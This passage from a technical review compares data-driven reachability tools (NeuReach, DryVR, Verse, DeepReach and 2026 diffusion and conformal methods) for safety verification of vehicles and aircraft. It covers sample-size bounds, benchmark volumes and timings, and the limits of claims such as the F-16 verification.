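The value falls quickly as n increases. With G = 2.7 and r equal to a tenth of R, it is 0.034% for two state variables, which a holdout test could certify with about 20,000 samples and no misses. For eight state variables it is about 10^−14, and the test would need about 5 × 10^14 samples. Longer time horizons also require more samples, because G can grow exponentially with time. Doubling the horizon in this example squares G, which multiplies the number of samples by about 7 for two variables and by about 3,000 for eight.

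Liu and colleagues also prove that no method based on independent samples can avoid this growth in the worst case if its estimate must not leave out or add anything by more than r. For the same R, G and r, 95% confidence requires at least about 210 samples with two variables and 1.3 billion with eight.

This lower bound is less of a problem for NeuReach than it seems. The proof compares two balls that each have a small hole in a different place, and the difficulty is telling where the hole is. A safety check doesn't require locating the hole, since an estimate that fills it in still contains every reachable state. But Dietrich and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that guaranteeing containment by enlarging the estimate requires extra assumptions about the system, such as a limit on how much it stretches distances, and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of state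 variables.

For typical systems, the number of samples needed for a more accurate estimate can grow more slowly than in the worst case. Liu and colleagues simulated robot arms with two to four links. Their fitted trends imply that halving the distance between the estimate and the true set takes about 12 times as many samples with four state variables and about 65 times as many with eight, compared with 16 and 256 times in the worst-case theory. When they used the results of earlier simulations to choose new starting states, the factor for eight variables fell to about 23.

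## How accurate, tight and fast NeuReach has been in tests

In Sun and Mitra's 2022 tests, NeuReach's estimates had about half the volume of DryVR's on three systems and a tiny fraction of it on a fourth, with similar errors. In later tests by Mitra's group, NeuReach usually took 25 to 57 times as long as DryVR, and its estimates were looser in at least one scenario. The tools performed different tasks in the two sets of tests, and that difference is a good guide to when NeuReach is worth using.

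### The 2022 tests

Sun and Mitra tested NeuReach on four systems. The Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test problem, and the jet-engine model have two state variables each. The third is a quadrotor with eight state variables, flown by a neural network, and the reachable-set estimate covers only its position. The fourth is the F-16 model, whose autopilot has to pull the aircraft up before it hits the ground, and the estimate covers airspeed and altitude.

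For each system, NeuReach was trained at its default settings and tested on 10 new initial sets, with 100 trajectories simulated from each. The error is the fraction of recorded states that fell outside the estimate. The volume is summed over all the time steps of a reachtube and averaged over the 10 initial sets. The units and the number of time steps vary between systems, so volumes are comparable only within a row.

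| System | NeuReach volume | NeuReach error | DryVR volume | DryVR error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 17.9 | 0.1% | 38.3 | 0.3% |
| Van der Pol | 39.2 | 0.1% | 76.4 | 0.2% |
| Quadrotor | 373.9 | 1.9% | 1,025,146 | 2.1% |
| F-16, initial balls | 28,154 | 0.4% | 62,652 | 0.4% |
| F-16, initial boxes | 31,466 | 2.5% | – | – |

The F-16 appears twice, once with balls as initial sets and once with boxes, because DryVR does not accept boxes. NeuReach's error was about six times higher with boxes, perhaps because a ball takes only seven numbers to describe, so 100 training sets cover the possible balls better than the possible boxes.

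A doubled area is a modest difference, since it makes the estimate only about 1.4 times as wide in each direction. But on the quadrotor, DryVR's volume was about 2,700 times NeuReach's, which makes its estimate about 14 times as wide in each of three directions, and it still missed slightly more states. DryVR's balls were presumably far too large at some times or for some initial sets, and too small for others.

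Sun and Mitra give two reasons for NeuReach's smaller volumes. A neural network can represent more patterns of widening and narrowing than DryVR's piecewise exponentials, and an ellipsoid can be narrow in one direction and wide in another. Their jet-engine plot shows that a circular initial set does not stay circular. They did not test the reasons separately, for example by training a network that returns balls.

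A third reason, which may matter as much, is that Sun and Mitra fitted DryVR's parameters only once, on NeuReach's training set, and reused them for every initial set so that both tools had the same data. DryVR normally fits new parameters for each initial set, which avoids the needlessly wide tubes that a single fit can give. The table therefore shows that NeuReach is the better tool for learning one function and reusing it, but not how it compares with DryVR in normal use.

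The comparison also doesn't show how close either tool came to the true reachable sets. Sun and Mitra left out equation-based tools, saying that NeuReach does not use equations and that those tools could not handle some of the systems. But the Van der Pol and jet-engine models have short, known equations, and a tight reference set for these two would have shown how much of the 17.9 or 39.2 was excess.

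Ten initial sets is also a very small sample. If NeuReach failed badly on a tenth of all initial sets, a test with 10 random sets would include none of the bad ones about 35% of the time. The difference between errors of 0.1% and 0.3% could easily be due to chance, but the difference in volume is large and appears on every system.

To study how λ affects the tradeoff between volume and error, Sun and Mitra trained NeuReach on the jet engine system 10 times at each of several values of λ. In the main tests they used λ = 0.03 for every system and saw no need to tune it for each one. But the error ranged from 0.1% to 2.5%, so a smaller λ is probably worth trying when low error matters on a complicated system.

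Training took several minutes. After that, NeuReach took about 0.3 milliseconds to estimate a reachable set for the quadrotor, on a workstation whose hardware description listed no dedicated graphics processor. At that rate, a tube of 200 time steps would take about 60 milliseconds, or less if the network processes many steps together. These times probably exclude the simulation that supplies the centres, which could take much longer with a slow simulator.

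### What "verified" means for the F-16

Sun and Mitra plot one F-16 reachtube in which the altitude stays above zero for the full 20 seconds, and they conclude that NeuReach verified the aircraft's safety. To their knowledge, this was the first successful verification of at least some scenarios in the benchmark by Heidlauf and colleagues.

NeuReach's F-16 tubes can't prove safety because they don't contain every reachable state. In the test with initial boxes, the error was 2.5%, so about 15,000 of the 600,000 recorded states (10 sets, with 100 trajectories per set and 600 time steps each) were outside their ellipses. Sun and Mitra don't report the error for the plotted tube alone.

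Many of those misses may be harmless. A state above the tube is no closer to the ground than the tube is, and a state with an unexpected airspeed may be at a safe altitude. But the error counts all misses equally. It is also an average over states, so it doesn't give the fraction of flights that stay inside the tube throughout.

The result does support the weaker claim that the estimated tube clears the ground and that most sampled states lie inside such tubes. For a single initial set, plain simulation can do better. If 691 random simulated flights all avoid a crash, we can be 99.9% confident that the probability of a crash is at most 1%, without computing a tube. NeuReach is more useful when the initial set keeps changing, because it can estimate a tube for each new set after one simulation instead of hundreds.

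### NeuReach and DryVR inside Verse

Mitra's group later built DryVR and NeuReach into Verse, its framework for scenarios with several vehicles. The user writes each vehicle's decision rules in Python, supplies a simulator for its motion and chooses a map. Verse then builds a tree in which each node combines the vehicles' current modes with the set of states they could be in. It uses one of the two tools to compute the reachable states over the next period, checks which decision rules those states could trigger, and adds a branch for every possible mode switch. It also checks the safety conditions at each node.

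Li and colleagues (2023) published the first timings, and Li and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended them on a different computer. All NeuReach times include training. Each car has four state variables, while each drone has six and uses a neural network controller.

| Scenario | NeuReach time | NeuReach nodes | DryVR time | DryVR nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cars, straight lanes (2023) | 914.9 s | 5 | 21.6 s | 5 |
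| Two drones, stacked corridors (2023) | 1,071.2 s | 5 | 18.7 s | 5 |
| Two cars, straight lanes (2026) | 204.3 s | 5 | 3.8 s | 5 |
| Two drones, stacked corridors (2026) | 161.0 s | 5 | 5.7 s | 5 |
| Two drones, figure-eight track (2026) | 412.9 s | 7 | 16.8 s | 8 |
| Three cars, curved lanes (2026) | 79.6 s | 1 | 9.2 s | 4 |
| Three cars, imported road map (2026) | 2,003.2 s | 49 | 41.5 s | 7 |

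In the 2026 article, Li and colleagues explain that NeuReach is slower because it trains a network for each mode. They attribute the 49 nodes on the imported road map to loose tubes, which can include positions where a car would be close enough to another to change lanes, even if no real trajectory reaches them. Verse then has to follow a lane change that could never happen, which can lead to more branches.

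The two causes seem to have contributed about equally on that map. NeuReach visited seven times as many nodes as DryVR and spent about seven times as long on each, making it 48 times slower overall. It took about 41 seconds per node both here and in the two-car scenario, which had only five nodes. Verse probably reuses trained networks very little, because extensive reuse should have reduced the time per node as the tree grew.

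Fewer nodes do not necessarily mean a tighter tube, because Verse stops at the first failed safety condition. In the curved-lane scenario, which is unsafe, it stopped at the first node with NeuReach, probably because a looser tube made the cars appear to come too close sooner. The figure-eight scenario was also unsafe in the 2023 tests, so NeuReach may have had seven nodes to DryVR's eight only because Verse stopped earlier.

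Li and colleagues don't explain why NeuReach's tubes were tighter in 2022 but looser in Verse. One likely reason is that, in Verse, DryVR can fit its parameters to each new set of starting states, as it was designed to do. Using DryVR, Verse verified that two drones in stacked corridors always stay at least a metre apart. The drones differ from the 2022 quadrotor, but the result suggests that DryVR's enormous volume in 2022 came largely from reusing a single fit.

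Another likely reason is that Verse requires every engine to return boxes aligned with the axes, so it cannot use a tilted ellipsoid directly. For the braking car two seconds after the start, the smallest ellipse around the slanted band of reachable states has an area of about 6.3. The smallest box around that ellipse has an area of 17.9, while a box drawn directly around the band has an area of 12. Converting ellipsoids to boxes therefore removes much of the advantage that Sun and Mitra attributed to the ellipsoids' shape.

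The timings also count all the training time as part of a single analysis. In the 2026 test with two cars, that analysis took 54 times as long with NeuReach as with DryVR. If the trained networks could be reused for later analyses in almost no time, NeuReach's total time would match DryVR's after about 54 analyses. The Verse timings don't include this reuse, which was the main reason for building NeuReach.

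### Which method to use

NeuReach makes most sense for users who will query the same system many times, with initial sets that a few numbers can describe. Its default training takes 1,100 simulations. DryVR needs about 20 for each new initial set, so NeuReach starts to save simulations after roughly 55 sets. The training may be worthwhile for fewer sets if an online check needs an answer within milliseconds.

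DryVR is the better first choice when there are only a few initial sets, the simulator is slow or the scenario has many modes. It needs little data and no neural network training.

If the equations are available, an equation-based tool can give a tighter result. When Li and colleagues compared Verse with one such tool, JuliaReach, on a line of four braking vehicles, JuliaReach guaranteed a gap of 12.0 metres between vehicles, close to the true minimum, and Verse only 4.3 metres. JuliaReach took 447 seconds, compared with 21.5 for Verse. On six standard benchmarks, JuliaReach gave the tighter final set in five, and Verse was faster in four.

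*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) also uses equations, training a neural network to solve a version of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. It works backwards from the unsafe states to estimate which starting states lead to a collision under the worst possible disturbance, however well the vehicle steers. For the other starting states, it provides steering commands that avoid a collision. NeuReach can't do this, because its simulator has a fixed controller and no disturbances.

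DeepReach takes far more computation. Training took 16 hours for a problem with three state variables and 25 hours for one with 10. Bansal and Tomlin say that prediction errors make it difficult to guarantee safety, and *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2026) reports that small errors in the learned function or its slope can lead to safety violations. Later versions address some of these limits. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) adds training data from an optimising controller and then verifies the learned safe sets. *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (2024) applies DeepReach to a vehicle with slipping wheels and a four-legged robot, so the method no longer strictly requires known equations.

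Two methods from 2026 include the error check that NeuReach's users have to add themselves. The first suits a single initial set whose reachable set has a complicated shape. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove noise from states at each time step. The model's error is low for states like those in its training data and high for others, so the method counts a state as reachable if the error is below a threshold set using separate trajectories. In their tests, the threshold kept the probability of missing a reachable state below 0.1% at every time step, with 80% confidence.

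This approach can represent holes and thin filaments that an ellipsoid would fill in, and it worked on a system with 8,192 state variables. But it needs a lot of data to learn the shape. On a chaotic oscillator, the overlap with a reference set (the shared area divided by the combined area) was 0.89 with a million trajectories but only 0.33 with a thousand. Each query took 0.14 milliseconds on a powerful graphics processor. This is not directly comparable to NeuReach's 0.3 milliseconds, because a query only tests whether one given state is reachable, while NeuReach computes a whole ellipsoid.

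*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method for noisy systems with few recorded trajectories. The method fits a linear model and uses it to move the initial set forward as a *zonotope*, a shape made by adding line segments together. It then widens the result by a margin based on the model's largest errors on separate trajectories. With as few as 59 of those trajectories, it can guarantee with 95% confidence that at least 95% of new trajectories stay inside from start to finish. Unlike NeuReach, it also accepts random noise.

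They also tested what happens when conditions change. In the hardest case, every trajectory started at a corner of the initial set and received a constant extreme input. The zonotopes still contained almost all the trajectories, while boxes fitted directly to the earlier states contained only 11%. Like those boxes, NeuReach's ellipsoids are fitted to observed states, so they may be similarly sensitive to a new controller or a new distribution of starting states. The evidence for the zonotope method comes from systems with only two and five state variables, and mostly from runs of five time steps. For a nonlinear system, the method needs a separate linear model for each step.

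### Limits that the developers name

One of the two limitations of NeuReach that Sun and Mitra name is that the simulator must be deterministic, which they consider too restrictive for autonomous systems with complex perception and vehicle models. A camera-based controller, for instance, may react differently to the same position depending on the light. A user can sometimes get around this by adding the unknown quantity to the state. A constant crosswind requires one extra variable, but sensor noise that changes at every time step could require hundreds.

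The other limitation is that every estimate is an ellipsoid. If some cars brake and others swerve, the reachable set may split into two separate parts, and a single ellipsoid must also cover the gap between them. Sun and Mitra planned to support more general simulators and other shapes. For Verse, Li and colleagues plan to replace boxes with star sets, which represent how the state variables depend on one another. In preliminary work, this reduced the diameter of reachable sets by up to 50%.

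Verse can handle sensor noise within fixed limits. In one example, it allows for an error of half a metre in the perceived position of each of the other vehicles. Li and colleagues acknowledge that fixed limits are too simple for perception based on machine learning, where the error depends on the vehicle's state, the lighting and the weather. They plan to add *perception contracts*, which are formal limits on the output of a perception network. These would help identify the operating conditions under which a vehicle relying on the network remains stable.
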